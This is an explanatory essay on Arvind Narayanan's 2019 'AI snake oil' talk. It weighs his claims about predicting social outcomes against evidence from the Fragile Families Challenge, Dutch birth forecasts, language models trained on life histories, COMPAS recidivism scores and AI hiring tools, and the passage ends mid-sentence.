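# Arvind Narayanan's 2019 talk "How to recognize AI snake oil" and its claims about predicting people

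## The 2019 talk, its three categories and how it spread

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the talk "How to recognize AI snake oil" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 18 November 2019. He argued that many products sold as artificial intelligence (AI) do not and cannot do what their sellers claim. He called this "snake oil", an old American name for a quack remedy, and saw a great deal of it in software that predicts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will do well in a job. Many people viewed the slides online, and over the next five years the talk grew into a graduate course and a book.

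Narayanan earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and did postdoctoral research at Stanford (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). He has directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy since July 2023. According to Princeton University's *Bio — Arvind Narayanan*, his other research uncovered how companies collect personal information and was among the first to show that machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes.

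Narayanan gave the talk at MIT's *2019 Arthur Miller Lecture on Science and Ethics*, a panel with Mar Hicks of the Illinois Institute of Technology. Fourteen months earlier, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University had complained at an MIT Technology Review conference that real advances were getting harder to tell from snake oil, as MIT Technology Review (2018) reported. Narayanan offered a way to tell them apart.

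### The argument of the slides

Narayanan began *How to recognize AI snake oil* with a company's promotional material for software that rates a job applicant's personality and suitability from a 30-second video. The company claimed to analyse body language and speech patterns rather than what the applicant said. Narayanan called the product "an elaborate random number generator", meaning that its scores were arbitrary. He had no test results to show and appealed instead to common sense and to what AI experts would think. In 2024 he told WBUR's *The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI* that he had looked for evidence that such a thing could work and found none. Journalists later ran experiments on tools of this kind. Narayanan said in a 2025 talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, that in 2019 he had only suspected what they would find.

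Narayanan hypothesized that personnel departments pay for tools that claim to predict job performance because "AI" is an umbrella term for related technologies, some of which have made real and famous progress. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat champions at the board game Go, which most experts would have thought impossible ten years earlier. AlphaGo has nothing in common with a hiring tool except the label, but sellers can use that label to benefit from AlphaGo's prestige. He also blamed credulous media for inflated public expectations of automation.

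He then sorted AI applications into three categories.

| Category | Examples on the slides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Content identification (the song-recognition app Shazam, reverse image search); face recognition; medical diagnosis from scans; speech to text; deepfakes | "Genuine, rapid progress" |
| Automating judgment | Spam detection; detection of copyrighted material; automated essay grading; hate speech detection; content recommendation | "Imperfect but improving" |
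| Predicting social outcomes | Criminal recidivism (committing a further crime); job performance; predictive policing; terrorist risk; at-risk children | "Fundamentally dubious" |

Narayanan argued that AI has improved quickly at perception because perception tasks have clear right answers. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so with enough data and computing power a program will learn the patterns that distinguish faces. He said AI matched or exceeded human accuracy on every perception task he listed, and that this accuracy was what made face recognition and deepfakes ethically worrying. Judgment is different because reasonable people disagree about what counts as hate speech or a good essay. A machine can learn from many human decisions, but some error is inevitable, and society has to decide what recourse to give someone whose post a platform wrongly removes. He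 doubted predictions of social outcomes because "we can't predict the future."

Narayanan called the scheme "incomplete & crude but useful" and noted that it leaves out robotics and game playing, so it has no place for AlphaGo, his own example of genuine progress. Deepfakes also fit awkwardly, because making a false image doesn't involve recognising anything. He put them under perception because the usual method at the time trained a network that generates images against one that tries to detect them.

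*Limits to prediction* (Narayanan and Salganik, 2020), the notes for a course that Narayanan taught with the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik, gave a stronger justification for the contrast between perception and prediction the following year. Narayanan and Salganik pointed out that recognising a cat in a photograph involves no future event, because the program infers the cat from a photograph that already exists. When someone's life is forecast, chance events accumulate between the facts on record and the outcome. They offered this difference as a heuristic for spotting tasks that may have no strong limit on accuracy.

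### How researchers score a prediction

Narayanan's evidence on social outcomes is statistical, and understanding it requires a few terms. A *feature* is one recorded fact about a person that a model may use as input, such as age or number of previous arrests. The model is a rule for turning features into a prediction, and a computer finds the rule by searching past cases whose outcomes are known. With thousands of features, some will match the outcomes by coincidence, and a model that relies on these matches predicts old cases well and new ones badly. Researchers therefore set some cases aside, called *held-out data*, and use them only to score the model.

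A common score for numerical outcomes is R², which compares the model's errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the model's squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors from guessing the average}}$$

R² compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone. Suppose three students score 50, 65 and 80 on a test. Guessing the average, 65, for each gives errors of 15, 0 and 15, whose squares add up to 450. A model that predicts 60, 65 and 70 has errors of 10, 0 and 10, whose squares add up to 200, so its R² is 1 − 200/450, or about 0.56. Perfect prediction scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan suggested that most people intuitively expect a rich record of a family's life to yield an R² between 0.5 and 0.8.

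To find out how much a model's complexity improves its predictions, researchers also score a *simple benchmark* on the same cases. This may be a regression with a handful of features, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, or a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand. Narayanan showed two such comparisons. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a mass collaboration of 457 researchers, the best models could use 13,000 features per family but hardly beat a regression with four. COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, did no better with 137 features than a regression with two, age and number of prior offences.

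### Three claims of different strength

Narayanan concluded from these results that AI is "not substantially better than manual scoring" based on a handful of features when forecasting social outcomes. He labelled this his key claim, called it falsifiable, and said he would change his mind or add caveats if contrary evidence emerged.

He recommended manual scoring rules instead, such as the points that drivers get on their licences for traffic offences. These points amount to a forecast of accident risk that any driver can check. He listed five harms of using AI in the same role: its need for personal data, the transfer of power from experts and workers to unaccountable technology companies, the lack of explainability, the distraction from interventions, and a misleading appearance of accuracy. He thought the lack of explainability was perhaps the worst of these. To illustrate it, he described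 a system in which a police officer enters a driver's details into a computer at every traffic stop, and one day the computer bars the driver from driving.

The talk's key claim is only that complex models barely beat simple ones. On the closing slide, Narayanan made the stronger claim that AI "can't predict social outcomes". His opening slide was stronger still, describing products that do not and cannot work. He doesn't separate these three claims, but each needs its own evidence.

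The evidence that prediction fails has to come from the models' low scores, because a narrow gap between models cannot show it by itself. If a model with 13,000 features and a model with four both reached an R² of 0.8, the extra features would not have improved the predictions, but people's lives would still be highly predictable.

A product with low scores can still be useful. In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, Collins (2026) calculates how much a model with an R² of 0.2 would help. That score is roughly the best that the Fragile Families models achieved on any outcome. If students' marks average 65 out of 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, then under certain assumptions the tenth of students whom the model ranks highest would average around 77. A school looking for the tenth who most need help would find close to 30% of them with the model, compared with 10%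 by picking at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what the school does with the list. Tutoring a child who would have managed anyway does little harm, but a similar mistake about a defendant can mean months in jail.

Narayanan himself recommended licence points, which are a prediction about people. If such predictions were useless, a points table would be useless too. He told WBUR in 2024 that banks' predictions of who will default are not very accurate but are still the best option lenders have. The evidence in the talk makes a good case for simple, open rules over complex, secret ones, but a much weaker case that predicting people "cannot work". The video-interview software fits that description best, and there Narayanan relied on the implausibility of the method and the sellers' failure to show that it worked.

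### From a forum comment to a book

In September 2025 Narayanan traced the talk to a comment he had read in 2018 or 2019 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and could never find again. The commenter distinguished problems by their *irreducible error*, the error that remains even for the best possible model because cases with identical recorded features turn out differently. Where irreducible error is low, as in computer vision, an elaborate model helps because there are intricate patterns to find. Where it is high, an elaborate model adds little to something like logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Narayanan found this obvious in retrospect and came to think that neglect of it explained much of the hype, including the belief that AI can predict crime accurately. High irreducible error would also explain why low scores and narrow gaps between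 models occur together, since it limits every model in the same way. But a narrow gap doesn't prove that irreducible error is high, because both models might be missing the same pattern.

Narayanan put the slides online the day after the talk and expected perhaps 20 people to look at them. *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* reports that people downloaded them tens of thousands of times and viewed his tweets about them 2 million times, and that within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. These figures are Narayanan's own, and in 2025 he remembered 30 or 40 invitations. He thought many people already suspected the products were fake but lacked the authority to say so.

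Commentary followed quickly. Edmon's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cited the slides on a Harvard research-computing blog on 20 November, and Boing Boing's *How to recognize AI snake oil* (2019) summarised the three categories the next day. By 28 November, O'Neill's *Beware of artificial intelligence 'snake oil'* (2019) had covered the argument in the New Zealand business press.

Data Language's *We need to talk about AI* (2019) objected that software predicts the future all the time, as when Google Maps estimates an arrival time, and that in bail and border control it only supports a human decision. The article argued that Narayanan's real message was that he did not want AI used in socially sensitive matters, and that he should have said so openly. The arrival-time example counts against the bare statement that we can't predict the future, but not against the talk's key claim, which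 compares two ways of making a prediction about people.

In *How to detect AI snake oil* (2019), a blogger who admired the slides wished for "more than one example". The slides contain two, but the complaint is partly fair. Narayanan wrote that the same sort of finding recurs in many domains, yet he showed no accuracy figures for job performance, predictive policing or terrorist risk.

Narayanan held off on the book because he did not think he understood the subject well enough. In autumn 2020, he and Salganik taught their course on whether everything becomes predictable given enough data and powerful algorithms. Their course notes are more tentative than the slides. Salganik had been surprised by the low R² values in the Fragile Families Challenge. His surprise confused Narayanan, who had no prior expectation of what the values should be. The notes also describe simple formulas as "almost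 as accurate" as machine learning in many domains, while the closing slide described them as "just as accurate" in most cases.

One of the students was Sayash Kapoor, who had worked at Facebook. Narayanan and Kapoor recalled that the readings showed strong limits to forecasting in virtually every field, with the apparent exception of civil wars, which AI predicted far better than older statistical methods in a series of recent papers. The two found errors in each paper that claimed an advantage for AI, and once they corrected them, the AI methods did no better than methods 20 years old. This supports the talk's key claim in a field the talk had not covered, although forecasting a war is very different from forecasting a person's life.

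In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) restated the point that "AI" is a broad term by imagining a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles harm the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks. The book also revised the three categories and redefined snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", as quoted in The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*. The words "as advertised" make the charge easier to defend, since a tool can fall short of its advertising and still be of some use.

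Narayanan returned to MIT on 17 April 2025 to present the book and discuss it with the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that none of the video-interview companies had yet released "a shred of evidence" that their software could predict job performance. Accounts of his argument did not always distinguish weak predictions from worthless ones. *How to spot real value in AI — and avoid the snake oil*, Murray's MIT Sloan report on the event, summarized the core argument as being that some tools, especially in hiring, lending and criminal justice, "simply don't work".

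## How well can individual lives be predicted? The Fragile Families Challenge and later tests

The talk's main evidence about people's lives came from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how American families were faring when their children turned 15. Narayanan showed the results in November 2019, four months before they appeared in a journal paper he co-wrote with many others. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) that even the best of 160 teams did not predict very accurately.

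The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. In later rounds they also questioned the child and teachers. They visited homes in those rounds to give vocabulary tests, weigh and measure the child, and observe the neighbourhood. Social scientists had already published more than 750 articles using these data.

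### How the Challenge worked

In 2017 the study team had collected the age-15 data but had not yet shared them with outside researchers, which made a fair contest possible. The organisers compiled 12,942 features for each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and chose six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

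Participants built their models using the six outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the outcomes for the other half, using some for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for the final scores, which nobody saw until the end. They received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. Because so many people tried so many methods on the same data, a poor result would be hard to blame on one team's lack of skill.

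The task was easier than real forecasting because the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of other children in the same study. A school making a real forecast would have to rely on older children's outcomes.

The organisers scored each team by its R² on the held-out families. A model scored 0 if it did only as well as guessing the average for the families whose outcomes the teams had seen, and below 0 if it did worse.

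The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The score for grades was 0.19, meaning the winning model's squared errors added up to 81% of those from guessing the average. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, so the typical error in grade points was only 10% smaller. If guessing the average typically misses a child's grades by 0.70 points on the four-point scale, the winning model misses by 0.63. For an outcome with an R² of 0.05, the typical error shrinks by less than 3%.

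The simple benchmark was a regression with four features chosen by an expert on the subject. Three described the mother at the time of the birth: her race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. This benchmark did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many of the other submissions. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, give the scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes:

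| Outcome | R² of the four-feature benchmark | R² of the best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver's layoff | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Caregiver's job training | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Eviction | 0.014 | 0.044 |

The best eviction model scored three times as high as the benchmark, but the benchmark scored almost zero, so the model's score was still very low. Domingue and colleagues also express the gains as winnings in a bet between two players. The benchmark sets the odds, and one player knows the better model's predictions. That player would expect to win about one cent per dollar on layoffs, half a cent on evictions and nothing on job training.

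The teams used very different methods, but for every outcome, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the real results. Combining the submissions therefore hardly helped. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as an eviction or a child with very high or very low grades. Schools and welfare agencies would often be looking for these families.

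The Challenge supports the talk's key claim, that complex models barely beat simple ones, and the separate claim that neither kind predicts well. But it tested only six self-reported outcomes in one study of a particular group of families. Salganik and colleagues expected predictability to vary with the outcome, the data, the population and the time between the features and the outcome.

The number of families was also small for models choosing among 12,942 features. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik doubted that a 13,001st feature would make a huge difference, since going from four to 13,000 had helped so little. He was less sure about the effect of adding families, saying "if we had a million times more families, who knows?"

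### Two kinds of error

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades at 15 were far above or below the winning model's prediction. Each family's lead interviewer knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction, and so was less tempted to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

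Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. One is irreducible error, which remains because people with identical records turn out differently. The best a model can do for such people is to predict their average outcome. The other is *learning error*, which arises because the model has not found that average. The two add up to the total:

$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

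$X$ stands for the features, $Y$ for the outcome, $\hat f(X)$ for the model's prediction and $E$ for an average. Suppose a group of children have identical records, but half get grades of 2.0 and half get 3.0. The best prediction is 2.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for every child, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 is 0.2 above the group's average, which adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04 and brings its average squared error to 0.29.

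The interviews gave examples of where irreducible error comes from. Bella's parents married soon after her birth and both had steady jobs, and her mother remembered Bella's childhood as happy. After the last features were recorded, Bella's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he got As again.

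No survey at age 9 could have recorded these events, but in other cases a better survey might have helped. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because her grandparents and a neighbour had looked after her when her mother could not. The survey had missed this support. Hennessey, who did much worse than predicted, had said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it did not reveal the physical fights between them.

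So error is irreducible only for a given set of features, and recording more about people can reduce it. The interviews don't show how much of the total error this could remove. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate the size of either part, and a story told years later may not identify what caused a child's bad grades.

The distinction also explains why the effect of "more data" depends on whether it means more families or more features. More families would reduce learning error, because the model could estimate each group's average more precisely, but would not change irreducible error. More features would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because they split people into smaller groups. Even if all 12,942 features were yes-or-no questions, they would allow 2^12,942 combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The Challenge teams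 had 2,121 families to learn from. Even a model that used only 1,000 features, singly and in pairs, would have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

### Births in the Netherlands

A Dutch contest came close to testing Salganik's question about size. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the first phase, the teams used a detailed survey, with 987 people for training and 395 for scoring. In the second, selected teams used government registers of the whole population, with about 4 million people for training, nearly 2,000 times as many as in the Fragile Families Challenge.

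Sivak and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of people the model flagged who did have a child) with recall (the share of people who had a child whom the model flagged). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76.

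These two scores are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample (22%) than in the registers (15%), and F1 tends to be higher for more common events. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues still found no advantage for the registers. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model made larger errors. Training it on more than about 100,000 cases barely improved its performance.

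The survey's big advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression using only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted models beat it. A second benchmark using basic facts such as age, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers, about a third of the winning scores.

The comparison favoured the teams, so this is weaker evidence against the key claim than it looks. Teams could choose how likely a birth had to be before their model predicted one, and several tuned this cut-off to maximise F1. The benchmarks used a fixed cut-off of 50%. When only 15% to 22% of people have a child, a weak model rarely puts anyone's chance above 50%, so it predicts few births and gets a low F1 score. The threefold gap therefore probably overstates how much the complex models had learned,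 and the smaller lead over the question about intentions may be overstated for the same reason.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score anyone could have achieved. They simulated people with known, fixed intentions and left to chance how quickly they conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall. The rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance, such as the unexpected end of a relationship. The contest results suggest that more cases alone will not raise the score much above 0.76, but they give no reason to think that 0.76 is the limit.

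### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 in the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best and scored it on families they had not used to choose it. For the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, their results were similar to the winning teams'.

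The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The simple benchmark was a regression on a single feature that a computer picked for its correlation with the outcome. The complex models' median gain over this benchmark was 0.01.

Some outcomes were much more predictable, and they show why the talk's claims need separating:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the one-feature benchmark | R² of the chosen complex model |
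|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor's diagnosis of asthma | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Child's height | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Household income was fairly predictable, but thousands of complex models predicted it no better than a single feature did. This fits the key claim but contradicts the broader statement that AI "can't predict social outcomes". For height, a simple model matched the complex one after a second feature was added. The complex model scored 0.62, almost twice as well as the benchmark, which used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-feature regression also reached 0.62.

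Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the sample, and they did not test language models or other recent methods. Their data come from the same families as the Challenge, so the study does not show whether its results hold for other populations. Salganik also co-wrote all four studies described so far in this section that measured or explained low predictability, including the Dutch one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) offers some support from elsewhere. It cites studies in which predictions based on a single feature, or only on information about a person's neighbourhood or district, rivalled more complex ones.

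### Evidence from language models

The best evidence on the other side comes from researchers who treat a life as a text. An early example was life2vec, a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) trained on the registers of six million Danes. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) credit it with showing that sequences of events contain information about mortality and other outcomes. In the Dutch contest, which involved predicting births, an adapted version of life2vec and a large language model each scored an F1 of 0.57 on the registers. An ensemble of decision trees, an older method that combines many sets of yes-or-no rules, won with 0.59. This result does not settle how well life2vec predicts deaths.

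Liu and colleagues built LifeSentence by further training an existing language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a German survey. In their main test, the model receives a person's history up to a random point and predicts the next event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, and the person's age when it happens. LifeSentence predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a decision-tree method, and 52.9% for logistic regression. It predicted both type and age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost and 8.6% for logistic regression.

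The timing result is a large gain over standard methods and the strongest evidence here that a complex model can find patterns simpler ones miss. But predicting the next event is very different from predicting a child's grades six years ahead. Some events follow almost automatically from others, as the end of military service follows its start. Liu and colleagues also assigned retirement at 67 to people with no record of retiring earlier, so a model could get some retirements right by learning that rule. Their main comparison omits the obvious simple benchmark, a table of which event usually follows which and after how long.

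In a Swedish study, whether a language model beat logistic regression depended on the measure used. Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025), in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, turned the records of 6.9 million people into short biographies and predicted who would move to another municipality within four years. A small language model and a logistic regression both scored 0.732 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for movers and non-movers. The language model was better at ranking movers above non-movers, scoring 0.467 to the regression's 0.409, where random ranking would score 0.136. This logistic regression was much more complex than a points table, since it could use up to 300,000 words and word pairs from the biographies.

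*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) presents the clearest challenge to the Fragile Families results. It used data from a study of children born in Britain in one week of 1958. At age 11, the children wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into a list of 1,536 numbers, added several hundred measures of vocabulary, style and errors, and used these to predict how much education the writers would have by age 33.

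Predictions based on the essays alone had an R² of 0.26. A benchmark using the child's sex and family background, which Wolfram designed to resemble the one in the Fragile Families Challenge, had an R² of 0.18. A more complex method using the same features raised that only to 0.19. The gain therefore came mainly from the information in the essays, although extracting it required a language model.

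Teachers' ratings of the same children at age 11 did slightly better than the essays, with an R² of 0.29, and Wolfram found that a linear model predicted about as well from the ratings as a complex one. Adding the essays to the ratings raised the R² by 0.07, so the essays contained some information that the ratings lacked. With genetic data as well, the R² reached 0.38, twice the family-background benchmark and twice the best Fragile Families score for grades.

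The British forecast covered 22 years and the American one only six, so outcomes further in the future are not always harder to predict. The choice of outcome may explain part of the difference in accuracy, since a person's highest qualification reflects many years of schooling, while one bad term could ruin Charles's grades. Cantrell and colleagues likewise found that measures combining several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than single answers. Even with an R² of 0.38, the typical error is still √0.62, or about 79%, of the error from guessing the average for everyone.

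## Do weak predictions make hiring and crime-risk tools useless?

COMPAS is the only commercial product whose accuracy Narayanan reported in the 2019 slides. Some American judges consult it when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It sorts defendants into ten bands by their risk of being arrested again, and its maker groups the bands into low, medium and high.

The figures came from *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). Dressel and Farid used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate racial bias in COMPAS. COMPAS was right 65% of the time about whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. A regression using only age and number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time. Dressel and Farid also paid 400 people online to make the same prediction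 from short descriptions of defendants, and they were right 62% of the time on average.

Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as having 137 features. The company behind it, equivant, disputed this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that the risk score uses only six and that most of the others assess a defendant's needs. If equivant is right, the comparison shows that six features did no better than two, which is weak evidence on whether complex AI beats simple rules.

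The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their regression on the data they built it from, which would inflate its accuracy. Any inflation was probably small, because a regression on two features has only three numbers to adjust and the data covered thousands of people. But the regression did benefit from being fitted to defendants from the same county as those it was tested on.

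Other research on crime better supports the talk's key claim. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of methods for predicting recidivism, reports that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Published claims that complex models do better also need checking, because the civil-war papers in which Narayanan and Kapoor found errors had passed peer review and had hundreds of citations.

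### What 65% accuracy means

An accuracy of 65% means little without knowing how often a person would be right by always guessing the more common outcome. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made this comparison look too favourable to COMPAS. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years. It correctly dropped those who entered the data too late, but kept 998 of them because police had already arrested them again. Removing these people changes the picture:

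| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "no" | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |

On the corrected data, COMPAS's advantage over always predicting that nobody will be arrested again falls from about ten percentage points to two. It is still much more accurate than a coin flip, although Narayanan told an MIT audience in 2025 that such tools are "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin", as Murray reported.

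The score can still be useful because COMPAS separates defendants to some extent, whereas guessing "no" for everyone gives a judge no way to tell them apart. In Barenstein's corrected data, 52% of the people rated medium or high were arrested again, compared with 24% of those rated low. A probation service with too few officers could use that difference to decide whom to see most often. The same figures are more troubling for a judge deciding whom to jail, because 48% of the people rated medium or high were not arrested again.

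The problem is more obvious with rarer outcomes. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) includes data on arrests for violent crime in Broward County, where 11% of defendants in the sample had such an arrest. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same accuracy as always guessing "no". The paper therefore also uses a measure of ranking called AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who is arrested again than to a randomly chosen person who is not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

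All these scores also count an arrest as a crime. Some people reoffend without being caught, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. The error also differs by race. Dressel and Farid noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A model could therefore predict arrests well partly by predicting where police look. Mayson argues in the Yale Law Journal that human predictions have this problem too, and that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion. In Mayson's view, such risks cannot justify coercion by the state.

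### Hiring tools since 2019

By 2025 Narayanan could cite experiments on video-interview software like the software in the talk's opening example. According to Murray, adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses produced "radically different scores" even when the underlying video was the same. A bookshelf has almost nothing to do with how well someone will do a job, so a score that depends heavily on one cannot be a good guide to job performance.

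At least one large seller now scores only applicants' words, not their face or voice. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested its interview platform, which is used by over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Applicants record answers to five questions, such as how they handled a time when they felt overwhelmed, and the software transcribes and scores the answers. It was trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated for qualities such as communication and adaptability. Because it imitates human ratings, it is closer, in the talk's terms, to automated judgment than to a direct forecast of job performance.

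Avery and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in 2024. Both the AI software and professional recruiters scored 1,019 completed interviews. About a year later, about 44% of the applicants had a new job or role listed on LinkedIn. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation above average was about 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores.

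The AI scores were therefore the better predictor, but both were very weak. The R² was 0.020 for the AI and 0.006 for the recruiters, and a model combining both with an automated score of the applicant's CV reached only 0.030. When Avery and colleagues put the AI and human scores in the same model, the AI's effect was larger, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone will do it well, because people who interview well may simply get more offers.

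The recorded interviews also deterred many applicants. Only 40% of those invited to one completed it, while 85% of a comparison group with no interview confirmed that they were still interested. Many well-qualified applicants dropped out too. Losing them could hurt an employer more than slightly better scores helped, although Avery and colleagues did not measure that trade-off.

Two other experiments used AI to conduct interviews but left the hiring decisions to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studied 70,000 applicants, most of them randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also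 reported increases of 18% in people starting a job and 17% in people still there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI helped by asking questions more consistently, which gave recruiters more relevant information.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interviewer's report helps recruiters choose whom to put forward. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. A hiring manager then interviewed the chosen candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen without them.

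Part of the benefit came from checking claims on CVs. In a second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether applicants had shown any proficiency. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI interviewer, and the study did not measure job performance. Again, about 75% of invited applicants never completed the interview.

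These results give an employer reason to try structured AI interviews, especially for junior jobs, where Aka and colleagues found the reports most informative. But asking a programmer to explain some code tests a skill the job requires, so the results don't support using software that judges body language.

### Are people any better?

The main objection to dismissing weak predictions is that someone has to make the decision anyway. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that a parole board must release some prisoners and an employer must choose among hundreds of applicants. If they don't use a model, they leave the prediction to a person who may be biased, tired or inconsistent. On this view, a tool with a low R² is worth using if it predicts better than the person it replaces.

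Inzlicht also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion of partial lotteries, which draw lots after an initial selection. Inzlicht argues that making any selection concedes that prediction has some value. But a lottery could still make sense among people whom nobody can reliably tell apart.

A lot of evidence supports the claim about human judgment. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) traces it to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The points table was at least as accurate as two prison psychiatrists. A later review of 136 comparisons found that formulas were clearly more accurate than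 experts in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly less accurate in under 6%.

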